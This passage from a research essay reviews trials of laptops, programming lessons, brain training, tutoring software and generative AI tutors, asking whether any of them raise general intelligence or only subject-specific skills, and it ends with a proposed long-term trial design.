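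Children in the winning families had better computer skills, but their school grades were lower by roughly a quarter to a third of an SD. There was also some evidence that they scored higher on Raven's matrices, by about 0.3 SD, or 4 to 5 IQ points. This would be a very large effect for a computer with little educational software, and it is odd because the same children did worse in mathematics. They mostly used the computers for games, and games full of moving shapes may be good practice for a visual puzzle like Raven's, in which case some of the gain was near transfer.

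Peru allowed a stronger test because in 2009 its government began supplying laptops to a random selection of poor rural schools, so researchers could compare these with similar schools that did not get them. One Laptop per Child, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab, had designed the laptop, the XO, to be a cheap and sturdy computer for children in poor countries. Each came with about 200 e-books and 39 applications, including three programming environments. Peru distributed 902,000 of them, more than any other country.

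*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of a laptop trial in 318 schools after 15 months. The laptop schools had gone from 0.12 computers per pupil to 1.18, and their pupils used computers much more at school and at home but scored no better in mathematics or language. The researchers considered the evidence of a benefit to general cognitive skills inconclusive. Their 2012 working paper on the same trial had put the cognitive gains at about 0.1 SD on each of three tests, including Raven's matrices.

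The laptops did no more for reasoning when children had them at home. In *One Laptop per Child at Home* (2015), Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues gave about 1,000 XO laptops to randomly chosen primary-school children in Lima. A few months later, these children scored about 0.8 SD higher on a test of using the XO, but their Raven's scores did not improve, and their teachers reported that the children put less effort into schoolwork. Malamud worked on both this trial and the Romanian study, so the trial was partly a check on the Romanian result with a better design.

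*Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest follow-up, in 531 other rural schools from the original random selection. In late 2013, four years after the laptops arrived, the researchers tested about 2,100 fifth- and sixth-graders in 140 of these schools. Pupils in the laptop schools scored 0.05 SD higher on Raven's matrices, which is less than one IQ point, and 0.03 SD higher on a test of processing speed and working memory. They scored 0.19 SD higher on a verbal fluency test, which gave them three minutes to write words beginning with a certain letter. That last result is borderline and is no longer significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

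| Trial | Time since the computers arrived | Difference on Raven's matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Romania, home vouchers | about a year | roughly 0.3 SD |
| Rural Peru, 318 schools | 15 months | about 0.1 SD, inconclusive |
| Lima, home laptops | a few months | no effect |
| Rural Peru, 531 schools | four years | 0.05 SD (95% range −0.12 to 0.21) |

The range in the last row includes both zero and the 0.1 SD from the first Peruvian trial, so the long-run study does not refute that result. It does make an effect as large as the Romanian one unlikely, at least in rural Peru.

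In *Laptops in the Long Run*, a revised version of the study, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) report no significant long-term effects on pupils' secondary school results, school completion or university enrolment. The pupils did get better at using computers.

All this is better evidence about handing out hardware than about what computers can teach. Teachers in the laptop schools were supposed to get a week's training, but in 2013 more than a third reported having had none. Teachers in the laptop schools used computers in class for only about 0.8 hours a week more than teachers in the other schools, who already used them for 3.7 hours. By then the other schools also had one XO laptop for every four pupils. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* that the main difficulty is often "not availability but effective use".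 A supporter of the human-machine loop could fairly reply that nobody in Peru tested an excellent program that children used every day.

### Programming as mental training

Programming might seem to train the mind better than merely owning a computer does. Nineteenth-century educators recommended Latin and geometry for a similar reason, according to American Educator's *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (2020). They expected subjects that demand logic to make pupils logical elsewhere. The psychologist Edward Thorndike challenged this idea by comparing pupils' test scores. He and Robert Woodworth had already proposed in 1901 that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

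Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, helped create Logo, a programming language in which children draw shapes by steering a "turtle" around the screen. In *Mindstorms* (1980), he argued that programming would lead children to examine their own thinking, because they have to spell out every step for the computer. He expected this to happen through free exploration, with little formal teaching.

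Pea and Kurland tested part of this claim at a private school in Manhattan in *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills* (1984). They studied planning because programmers do a lot of it. Their first study had 32 children, half aged about 9 and half about 12. Half of each age group was learning Logo and spent about 30 hours programming over the year. Each child used a map of a classroom to look for the shortest route for doing six chores, such as watering the plants and feeding the hamster. The chores required at least 39 separate actions. Children improved their plans when they stopped treating chores like washing the tables and pushing in the chairs as separate jobs, and instead did everything in one part of the room before moving on.

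Pea and Kurland tested the children twice, four months apart, and found no advantage for the Logo children in how efficient their plans were, how they revised them or what kinds of decisions they made. The younger Logo group's average score for its final plans rose from 70 to 86, while the younger control group's rose slightly more, from 47 to 67. A year later the researchers repeated the experiment with a version of the task that was much closer to programming, in which children gave commands to a robot on a computer. The Logo children still did no better than the controls.

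The studies were small, and the first, with eight children in each group, could easily have missed a modest benefit. The groups were not random, since the researchers picked Logo pupils who had already spent a lot of time on it, and the first test came after two months of programming. Pea and Kurland thought it very plausible that programming can discipline thinking if teachers use it to teach thinking skills explicitly. Their results count against the claim that it will do so when children are left to explore.

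Douglas Clements reported a better result in *Metacomponential Development in a Logo Programming Environment* (1990). He randomly assigned 48 third-graders to 26 weeks of Logo or to a control group. The Logo pupils did significantly better in an interview that assessed how they managed their own problem-solving. Clements attributed this partly to the explicit teaching, and thought Logo might affect planning less than other processes. Both points fit Pea and Kurland's findings.

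*The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) pooled 539 results from 105 studies with about 9,100 participants, who programmed for an average of 25 hours. The average gain was 0.75 SD on tests of programming itself (near transfer) and 0.47 SD on everything else (far transfer). The far-transfer gains were 0.73 SD in creative thinking, 0.57 in mathematics, 0.37 in reasoning and 0.28 in school achievement outside mathematics and literacy. Literacy did not improve. If the reasoning gain were a gain in g, it would be worth between 5 and 6 IQ points, which would be a lot for 25 hours of programming.

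But the far-transfer average depends heavily on what the comparison group did. Pupils who learned programming scored 0.64 SD higher than controls who received no special treatment, and only 0.15 SD higher than controls who were given another activity (an active control group). About 70 per cent of all the results came from studies with untreated controls, so the average mostly reflects the weaker design.

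Active controls shrink the effect because a programming course also gives pupils a new activity and extra attention from an enthusiastic adult. Pupils may also try harder on the final test because they expect to have improved. An active control group has most of these advantages too, so the remaining difference is closer to the effect of programming itself. The alternative activity may also teach some reasoning, which would make 0.15 SD an underestimate of programming's benefit compared with no course. But for a school with a fixed number of hours, the relevant comparison is with another good use of the time.

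Two other details in the data weaken the case for a general effect. The courses ranged from 2 to 120 hours, but the longer ones did not produce larger gains. If programming strengthened reasoning as exercise strengthens muscle, longer courses should help more, although the studies differed in so many other ways that this is only suggestive. Some of the skills counted as far transfer may also have been close to what was taught. Several studies taught pupils to draw geometric shapes in Logo and then tested their understanding of geometry. Scherer and colleagues acknowledge this but still conclude that far transfer is real, because programming shares subskills with other kinds of problem-solving. This is Thorndike's theory, which predicts that the benefits will run out as tasks become less like programming.

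### Training the mind directly

The most ambitious attempt to teach reasoning used teachers and printed lessons instead of computers. Around 1980 Venezuela had a minister for the development of human intelligence, and the government commissioned a course from Harvard psychologists, the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, and Venezuelan educators. *Teaching Thinking Skills* (Richard Herrnstein, Raymond Nickerson, Margarita de Sánchez and John Swets, 1986) described the trial, which involved about 900 seventh-graders. Roughly half had more than fifty lessons over a school year in skills such as classifying objects, analysing arguments, solving problems and making decisions, while pupils in matched schools followed the normal timetable.

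The pupils who took the course improved more on every kind of test, but by very different amounts. Their extra gain was about 0.4 SD, or about 6 IQ points, on the Otis-Lennon, a widely used school ability test. It was only about 0.1 SD on Cattell's Culture Fair test, a set of abstract puzzles similar to Raven's matrices. The largest gains were on tests the team had written to match the lessons. One would expect this pattern if the course mainly taught particular skills, and the Otis-Lennon required more of them than Cattell's puzzles did.

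The trial is still among the most encouraging evidence for link 2, because the sample was large, the course lasted a whole year, and the gains showed up on tests that the course's designers had not written. Its main weaknesses are that the controls had no alternative course and that nobody tested the pupils again years later, so we don't know whether those 6 points lasted into adulthood. The project lost its political support when the government changed.

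Psychologists later tried a cheaper approach, having people practise simple tasks on a screen and hoping to strengthen the mental abilities that reasoning depends on. Much of this work trained working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and manipulate at once. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues had young adults follow two streams of information, one seen and one heard, and say when an item matched the one several steps earlier. After up to 19 days of practice, they had gained more on a matrix test than people who had not trained, and those who practised longer gained more. If this result had held up, a simple program could have raised fluid ability in a few weeks.

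The claim that memory training raises intelligence did not hold up well against better control groups. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* assigned adults aged 18 to 40 to six weeks of memory training, to training in processing speed, or to no training. The trainees got much better at the tasks they practiced. On the tests of fluid ability, which included an advanced version of Raven's matrices, all three groups improved by similar amounts, probably because they were taking the tests for the second time. Without a control group, these gains would have looked like a rise in intelligence.

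The biggest trial started as a project with a BBC science programme. Adrian Owen and colleagues, in *Putting Brain Training to the Test* (2010), analysed 11,430 viewers who trained online for six weeks. One group practised reasoning, planning and problem-solving, a second practised memory, attention, visual tasks and arithmetic, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions on the internet. Both training groups improved considerably at the games they played, but their small gains on four tests they had not practised were no larger than the control group's. Participants completed about two dozen short sessions on average, which defenders of brain training said was too little. With so many participants, though, the researchers could have detected even a very small benefit.

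Longer training has not produced clearer transfer. In *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, 103 healthy older adults spent three months on either a commercial brain-training app or an active control task, and the app's users improved only on what they had practised. In *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training*, Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer (2019) analysed data on 60,222 people and found that those who had chosen to use brain-training programs did no better in working memory, reasoning or verbal ability. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because people who worry about their memory may be more likely to buy the programs. *Evaluating Weaknesses of “Perceptual-Cognitive Training” and “Brain Training” Methods in Sport*, a critique of similar products for athletes, also finds the evidence for transfer beyond the practised task unconvincing.

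The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have reviewed most of this field, including chess lessons, music lessons, video games and working-memory training, and they think the failure is general. In 2016 they estimated the average benefit of chess lessons at 0.34 SD, but very few of the studies had active controls. In 2019 they and several colleagues combined the existing meta-analyses and found that far transfer fell to about zero once they allowed for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results. They maintained this conclusion in *Cognitive Training: A Field in Search of a Phenomenon* (2023).

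Scherer and colleagues thought that Sala and Gobet had dismissed programming too quickly. In a review of video games, Sala and colleagues had called Logo's record unsatisfactory based on two studies. Scherer and colleagues considered this judgement to be on "shaky legs" because many Logo studies had positive results. Their positions are closer than this suggests, because an effect of 0.15 SD with active controls is not far from zero. The Venezuelan course is harder to fit into Sala and Gobet's account. It spent a whole year teaching reasoning strategies, whereas most of the training they reviewed had people practise a game or a narrow task and left them to work out any wider lessons themselves.

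### Gains that fade

The educational loop works only if pupils keep their gains until they are old enough to design computers. The best evidence on how long such gains last comes from programs for very young children, which have raised IQ more reliably than brain training has. In *The Environment in Raising Early Intelligence* (2015), the psychologist John Protzko combined 39 randomised trials with 7,584 participants. On average, the gains faded after the programs ended because the children in them lost their advantage, not because the other children caught up, as some had supposed.

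One explanation is that these programs never raised g, and may only have taught children to do well on particular parts of an IQ test. Those skills would matter less on tests for older children. Protzko checked this in 2016 with data on 985 children of low birth weight, some of whom had received home visits and special day care until the age of three. As far as the tests could show, the program had raised g at that age, but the gain had disappeared by the age of five. Passing the test for far transfer at the end of a course therefore doesn't guarantee a lasting effect.

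IQ gains don't always fade. The Abecedarian Project in North Carolina gave children from poor families full-time educational care from infancy to age five, and at 21 they still scored about 4 IQ points higher than the control group. But the study included only 111 children, and the program was far more intensive than any teaching software. Most of the families were very poor, so the care may have made up for disadvantages that the average child doesn't face.

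A defender of the loop could reasonably argue that children lose their gains because the stimulation stops, and that software could continue it throughout school. But this changes the proposal from a course with a lasting effect on children's intelligence to one that works only while it continues. Only the gain that remains in the working adult counts towards *a*. If a program raises ability by 0.2 SD and three quarters of that fades, *a* is 0.05, and *b* would have to be 20 for the loop to sustain itself.

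### Software that teaches its subject

Optimism about teaching software often starts from *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. It reported experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, in which pupils studied probability or cartography for about three weeks. Some had ordinary lessons in a class of about 30, and others had a personal tutor and regular tests with corrections. The average tutored pupil finished 2 SDs (sigmas) above the average of the ordinary class, ahead of about 98 per cent of it. Since no country can afford a tutor for every child, Bloom challenged researchers to find an affordable method that worked as well.

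Few later studies of tutoring have come close to 2 SDs. A 2011 review by Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist, found that human tutors raised scores by about 0.79 SD compared with no tutoring. He pointed out that Bloom's tutored pupils had to reach a higher score before moving on than pupils in the regularly tested classes, which may account for some of the result. More surprisingly, he found that programs that followed a pupil's working and gave hints at each step raised scores by 0.76 SD, almost as much as human tutors. Programs that only marked the final answer raised them by about 0.31 SD.

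This is good evidence for link 1, at least in subjects such as mathematics and physics where a program can check each step. James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher found much the same in 2016, with a median gain of 0.66 SD across 50 evaluations of such programs. Their result also depended on the test. The average gain was 0.73 SD on tests that researchers or teachers had written to fit the lessons, but only 0.13 SD on standardised tests, which cover a subject more broadly. Most of the benefit therefore disappeared even on tests of the same subject, which are much closer to the lessons than a test of general reasoning such as Raven's matrices.

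A large effect size in SDs can reflect knowledge of one topic rather than a gain in intelligence. Suppose some pupils spend an afternoon learning 20 words of Swahili. Pupils who skipped the lesson know one word on average, with an SD of 1, and those who attended know 19. The effect is 18 SDs, but nobody has become more intelligent. The effect is so large because people who haven't studied a topic differ little in how much they know about it. Bloom's 2 SDs came from a similar situation, in which pupils who all started with little knowledge of a new topic differed after a few weeks' work on it.

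The same conclusion follows from the formula that splits a test score into general ability, g, and a specific skill, *s*. Suppose λ is 0.6 for an algebra exam, so a rise of 1 SD in g adds 0.6 SD to the score. If tutoring software produced Kulik and Fletcher's 0.66 SD purely by raising g, g must have risen by 1.1 SD, or about 16 IQ points. The pupils would also have become much better at vocabulary, matrix puzzles and nearly everything else psychologists test. A gain in *s* explains the algebra marks without any of this, and is what one would expect from algebra lessons.

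The most impressive program of the period was the Digital Tutor, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, commissioned around 2009 to train the Navy's new information technology (IT) staff. Its developers recorded 24 expert tutors teaching recruits one to one and modeled the software on these sessions. It set realistic problems, questioned recruits about their reasoning and called in a human instructor when a recruit got stuck. Recruits who finished early got harder problems instead of free time. The course took 16 weeks.

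Fletcher and John Morrison evaluated the Digital Tutor for the Defense Department by comparing its graduates with those of a 35-week classroom course and with experienced technicians from the fleet. In troubleshooting exercises that closely resembled work on a ship, the Digital Tutor teams solved 104 of the 140 problems they attempted (74 per cent), the fleet teams 52 of 100, and the classroom teams 33 of 87 (38 per cent). The Digital Tutor teams' average score per problem was about 0.9 SD higher than the fleet teams' and 1.2 SD higher than the classroom teams'. They also caused less damage to the network and took fewer unnecessary steps.

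The Digital Tutor results are very encouraging for the version of the loop that only needs more and better programmers. They suggest that good software can produce skilled technicians in less than half the usual time, although saving 19 weeks makes little difference to a generational lag of 20 years. They are much weaker evidence that the recruits became more intelligent, and the network security test counts against that interpretation. The developers had no expert tutor for security, so recruits learned it mostly from lectures, and it was the only test on which they did not outperform the other two groups. If the Digital Tutor had raised their general ability, they should have had some advantage there too.

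## Trials of generative AI tutors

Older tutoring programs could give only hints that somebody had written in advance. A large language model, the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT, writes new text in reply to whatever a pupil types, so it can discuss her particular mistake in almost any subject, but it can also do her homework for her. Researchers started randomised trials in schools within a year of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. By December 2026, Stanford SCALE's *Research Study Repository*, a database of research on AI in education, listed 172 randomised trials, though some concern lesson planning or mental health.

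Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does during practice, from learning, what they can still do later. A chatbot can raise performance by supplying answers, but that is an effect with the technology, and only effects that remain without it count towards link 2. Most of the data that AI companies collect can't separate performance from learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the largest such source, built from over four million conversations with an AI assistant, mainly records skilled professionals using abilities they already have. The useful evidence comes from trials that tested people after taking the AI away.

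### Tutors designed to teach

In one of the most encouraging trials, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues gave 194 undergraduates in a Harvard physics course two lessons, one in a classroom where students worked actively on problems and one with an AI tutor the team had built for the course. On tests straight after the lessons, students gained roughly twice as much from the tutor as from the classroom. The classroom was a demanding comparison because the course was already "very, very well taught", according to Miller in Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). But each student had only one lesson with the tutor, and the tests didn't measure how much they remembered a month later.

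LearnLM is a Google language model adjusted for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) tested it in May and June 2025 on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. The pupils used Eedi, an online mathematics platform. A pupil who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a pre-written hint or a live chat, which was randomly assigned to a human tutor or LearnLM. Human tutors read every message LearnLM drafted before it was sent, and approved 76 per cent with at most a tiny change, such as deleting an emoji. When they stepped in, it was often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience.

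The researchers then looked at the first question of the next unit, which pupils answered without help. Those who had chatted with LearnLM got it right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent after a human tutor and 56 per cent after a hint. LearnLM's lead over hints is secure, but its lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The team calls this knowledge transfer, but it is near transfer because each unit builds directly on the one before.

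AI can also advise a human tutor. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a spring 2024 trial in which 1,000 elementary school pupils chatted online with tutors. Some of the tutors had Tutor CoPilot, a tool that suggests three replies. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and up to 9 points more likely if the tutor was inexperienced or had low ratings. Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their thinking.

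*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, tested a tutor that also chose what students should practise. Students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python course in 2025. All had an AI chatbot that tended to withhold answers. Half worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, the software estimated each student's starting level, speed of learning and likely ceiling, and updated these estimates using the number of serious attempts each problem took and the quality of the student's questions to the chatbot. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems, chose the one with the highest predicted performance, and set its first problem. It repeated the process after each problem.

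The 770 students in the analysis took a written exam without AI, and those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher. The gain seems to have come from greater engagement with the practice. Both groups had the chatbot, so the trial does not measure the chatbot's own effect. The trial is still notable for its length and size. Chung and colleagues tallied 44 earlier studies of ChatGPT's effect on learning, of which 31 lasted eight weeks or less, and the typical study had fewer than 40 students in each group.

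Google also supported a larger trial in Sierra Leone, in 12 schools with 1,763 pupils. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by the LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, describes how teachers in half of the mathematics classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced a topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. The other classes had their normal lessons. At the end, the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher on a mathematics test written by an outside organisation, with a wide 95 per cent range of 0.03 to 0.49.

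Part of that gain may have come from the new lesson format, working in pairs or the novelty of tablets. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more, with the estimated benefit rising by 0.2 SD for each additional SD in their starting score. This matters for fairness, but it would not necessarily weaken the human-machine loop, since most people who design computers were good at mathematics at school.

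### What happens in ordinary lessons

Khan Academy, a non-profit provider of free online lessons, launched Khanmigo in 2023, a tutor that asks guiding questions and withholds answers. In *One Click Away* (2026), the economists Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low report on its use over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily sessions for pupils who were behind in mathematics. The remaining grades kept their usual sessions, which often included other practice software without a chatbot.

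The grades with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 SD over a school year, and about 0.08 SD in the second year. The estimate for a pupil who took part for the whole second year is 0.14 SD. These are respectable results for a program that costs roughly $15 per pupil per year. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy alone, but a comparison with other studies suggests that the AI added little, because Khan Academy practice without Khanmigo seems to produce about as much learning per hour.

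Pupils seldom messaged Khanmigo. Nearly all tried it, but the median pupil sent it no messages on two thirds of the days they practised, and messaged it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were very short answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. LA School Report describes similarly low use of another AI tutoring program, whose pupils were supposed to spend an hour a week on it but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

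A better language model might not solve this problem. LearnLM made only five factual errors in 3,617 messages, so the quality of explanations may no longer be the main obstacle. Confused pupils often don't know what to ask, or would rather not ask. Khan Academy has since redesigned the site so that Khanmigo starts the conversation, which may work better than relying on pupils to start it.

Two other trials found no significant benefit. In *Putting AI to the Test*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 8,647 pupils from 315 primary school classes in rural China to AI-personalised practice software, similar software without personalisation, or other educational activities. The AI version did not significantly improve achievement, and the sample was large enough to rule out anything but a trivial gain. The researchers do not describe the software as a conversational tutor, so this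 is better evidence about personalised practice than about chatbots. *Interact More, Learn More*, a trial of a generative AI tutor in a university marketing course, found no significant effect on students' grades, interest in the subject or confidence. Students who used the tutor more did no better than those who used it less.

### Good practice, poor tests

The best-known evidence that chatbots can harm learning comes from a trial at a large high school in Turkey. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, two of whom later worked on the Taipei tutor, published the results in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with only their textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT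 Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints without revealing the answer.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with GPT Base solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the control group, but scored 17 per cent lower on a test without AI. Pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems, but only matched the control group on the test. GPT Tutor's hints therefore prevented the harm, but the improvement in practice led to no extra learning that the test could detect. A school that looked only at practice scores would have overestimated how much both programs helped pupils learn.

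The trial most relevant to whether AI makes people better at building machines involved people who already write software. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. After at most 35 minutes, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

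The programmers with the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 SD, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster. Some had spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which gave them more practice. With 26 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. But if engineers learn less about their tools each time they use AI, they may become worse at checking what it produces.

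In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues tested whether AI also makes people give up sooner. In their first experiment, US adults worked on 12 fraction problems, some of whom had GPT-5 in a sidebar. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning and everyone got three more problems. Those who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these, against 74 per cent for the control group. However, Liu and colleagues had excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants could meet that threshold by copying the AI's answers but not on their own, so the control group was left with stronger participants.

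The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fraction problems before anyone could use the AI. Among the 585 adults who remained, the AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the control group 77 per cent, a much smaller gap of 0.2 SD. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, 10 per cent against 7, but this could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues report similar harm in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. The evidence that AI worsened performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced persistence.

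Missed practice could explain most of these results. A pupil who copies a dozen answers about fractions gets less practice than one who works them out. The first pupil may learn less as a result, but this doesn't imply that the AI damaged an ability they already had. Such losses could still add up over years of schooling. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) tracked 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months and compared those who took up generative AI at different times. After pupils adopted it, their homework scores rose by 18 per cent and they finished the work faster, but within six months their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 per cent.

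Those pupils chose when to start using AI, so something else may have caused part of the fall. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of a child whose parents leave to work in another city. Her marks might drop, and she might turn to a chatbot for help, without the chatbot causing the drop. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such events can't be the whole explanation, because pupils who do not use AI almost never suffer such a large decline. Their result is a reason to worry, but it is weaker evidence than a trial, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* is right to treat large-scale harm as unproven.

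### Who does the thinking

Whether a tool helps people learn seems to depend largely on whether they do the recalling and reasoning themselves. One of the problems in Liu and colleagues' experiments was (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. To solve it, a learner has to remember that the fractions need a common denominator, rewrite 1/2 as 4/8, subtract to get 3/8, multiply, and reduce 15/48 to 5/16. Each step gives her practice in recalling a rule and deciding where it applies. If she types "answer?" and the chatbot replies 5/16, she gets none of this practice. If a tutor instead asks what she should do about the 1/2, she has to recall the rule and work through the remaining steps herself.

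The ways people used the AI in the harmful trials fit this explanation. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern in recordings of their programmers. The four who only pasted in the assistant's code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent and were nearly as fast. Two let the assistant write the code but then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86 per cent.

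These groups are tiny, and nobody assigned people to them. Curious people probably ask more questions and would also learn more without AI. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) gives slightly better evidence because its tool, VibeCheck, requires novice programmers to explain the AI's code back to it. They took about 14 minutes longer but understood the code well enough to maintain it.

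A chatbot can do some of a learner's work without harming learning, provided it is not the work that the learner needs to practise. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of the sessions allowed any AI tool, and about two thirds of the students in those sessions used one. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the rest. A week later, about three quarters of the gain remained, and their new, unaided essays were clearer and more relevant to the question.

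The tasks differed from those in the Turkish trial, which may explain why the results look opposite. Pupils in Turkey had to solve test problems like those the chatbot had been solving for them. Contractor and Reyes tested students' knowledge of their topic, and the AI had mainly saved them some drafting. Students who were allowed AI spent 12 per cent less time writing and 10 per cent more time reading and searching for information. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain a concept. Those who used it mainly to write their essays produced better ones at first, but this advantage was gone a week later. The tests were very short, with five questions in the first session, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

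*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested whether students learn more from an AI tutor if they work alone first, as the researchers expected. The trial gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook for a test later in the session. Students who had an AI tutor the whole time scored 0.34 SD higher than students with only the textbook. Students who got the tutor after ten minutes of reading did not score significantly higher than the textbook group. They tended to send it a burst of long questions as soon as it appeared, while students with constant access used it gradually as they read. The difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant, but the trial does not support requiring students to work alone before they use AI.

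Withholding answers isn't enough either. GPT Tutor and Khanmigo both withheld them, and neither clearly taught more than similar practice without AI. Pupils can't copy answers from a chatbot that withholds them, but those who click through its hints or ignore them still avoid the work and learn little. The AI tutors with the best results were mostly part of a lesson or course that gave pupils other reasons to make an effort, such as the classroom discussions in Sierra Leone and the certificate in Taipei.

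The distinction also matters for link 3, because people who have learned very different amounts can produce the same work with AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that doesn't prevent AI use, and checked which of them reached two international competitions that ban it. The results were consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who had used AI alongside their own practice and excluding those who had used it as a substitute. A company that hired programmers based on their AI-assisted work could not tell the two groups apart.

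### What the final tests covered

None of these 13 randomised trials, counting Liu and colleagues' three experiments as one, includes a test of general ability or far transfer among its main results. The main learning results all concern the subject, and often the exact topic, that people had just studied or practised.

| Trial | Time with the AI | Final test, without AI | Difference from comparison group |
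|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | 25 minutes | the textbook passage | +0.23 SD (both AI groups) |
| Contractor and Reyes | up to 35 minutes | the assigned topic | +0.27 SD |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | eight weeks | school mathematics | +0.26 SD |
| Chung and colleagues | five months | Python | +0.15 SD (both groups had a chatbot) |
| Oreopoulos and Low | a school year | school mathematics | +0.06 to +0.08 SD |
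| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | about 15 minutes | three fraction problems | −0.20 SD |
| Shen and Tamkin | up to 35 minutes | the Trio library | −0.74 SD |

Subject tests are a sensible way to find out whether a mathematics tutor teaches mathematics. But, as with the older tutoring software, scores on them can rise without any change in g. The short trials would also be poor tests of whether tutoring changes g, since half an hour with a textbook and a chatbot is unlikely to improve a person's general reasoning.

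Persistence is the outcome most likely to affect many kinds of test at once. A pupil who learns to stick with hard problems might do better on all of them, including Raven's matrices, while one who gets used to instant answers might do worse. The only evidence so far, from Liu and colleagues, is negative but weak. They measured persistence within minutes and on the same kind of task. Chen (2025), in *Effects of GenAI on Rural Children Creativity*, registered a trial in 17 Chinese primary schools to compare generative AI with a search engine in an after-school program. Creativity is further from an ordinary syllabus than fractions are, but a creativity test would not measure g.

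### A trial that would test link 2

A direct test would have to run for years and measure things the tutor never taught. Researchers could randomly assign whole schools rather than individual pupils, because pupils in the same school would share the software. Children of about nine would be suitable, since they can use a text-based tutor and have most of their schooling ahead of them. One group of schools would get the best available AI tutor for mathematics, science and writing, with teachers who had time to build it into lessons. A second would spend the same time on good tutoring software of the older kind. A third would get an equally new and attractive activity led by adults, such as small-group projects.

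The third group would serve as an active control, which studies of programming and memory training often lacked. The second would separate the effect of progress in machines from that of well-organised practice, a separation the Khanmigo trial could make only by relying on other studies. The difference between the first two groups also corresponds to *a* in the loop, the rise in ability from a step of machine progress.

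Everyone would take several reasoning tests before the program, at the end of it, and again in early adulthood. The tests would differ from the lessons and from one another, and could include Raven's matrices and tests of verbal reasoning, spatial ability and working memory. Under Spearman's formula, if g rose by 0.1 SD, scores should rise by about 0.08 SD on a test with a λ of 0.8 and by about 0.05 SD on one with a λ of 0.5, whatever the tests were about. If pupils had only learned particular skills, their gains would be largest on the tests most like the lessons and close to zero elsewhere. The adult tests would show whether the gains had faded, as gains from programs for young children usually have.

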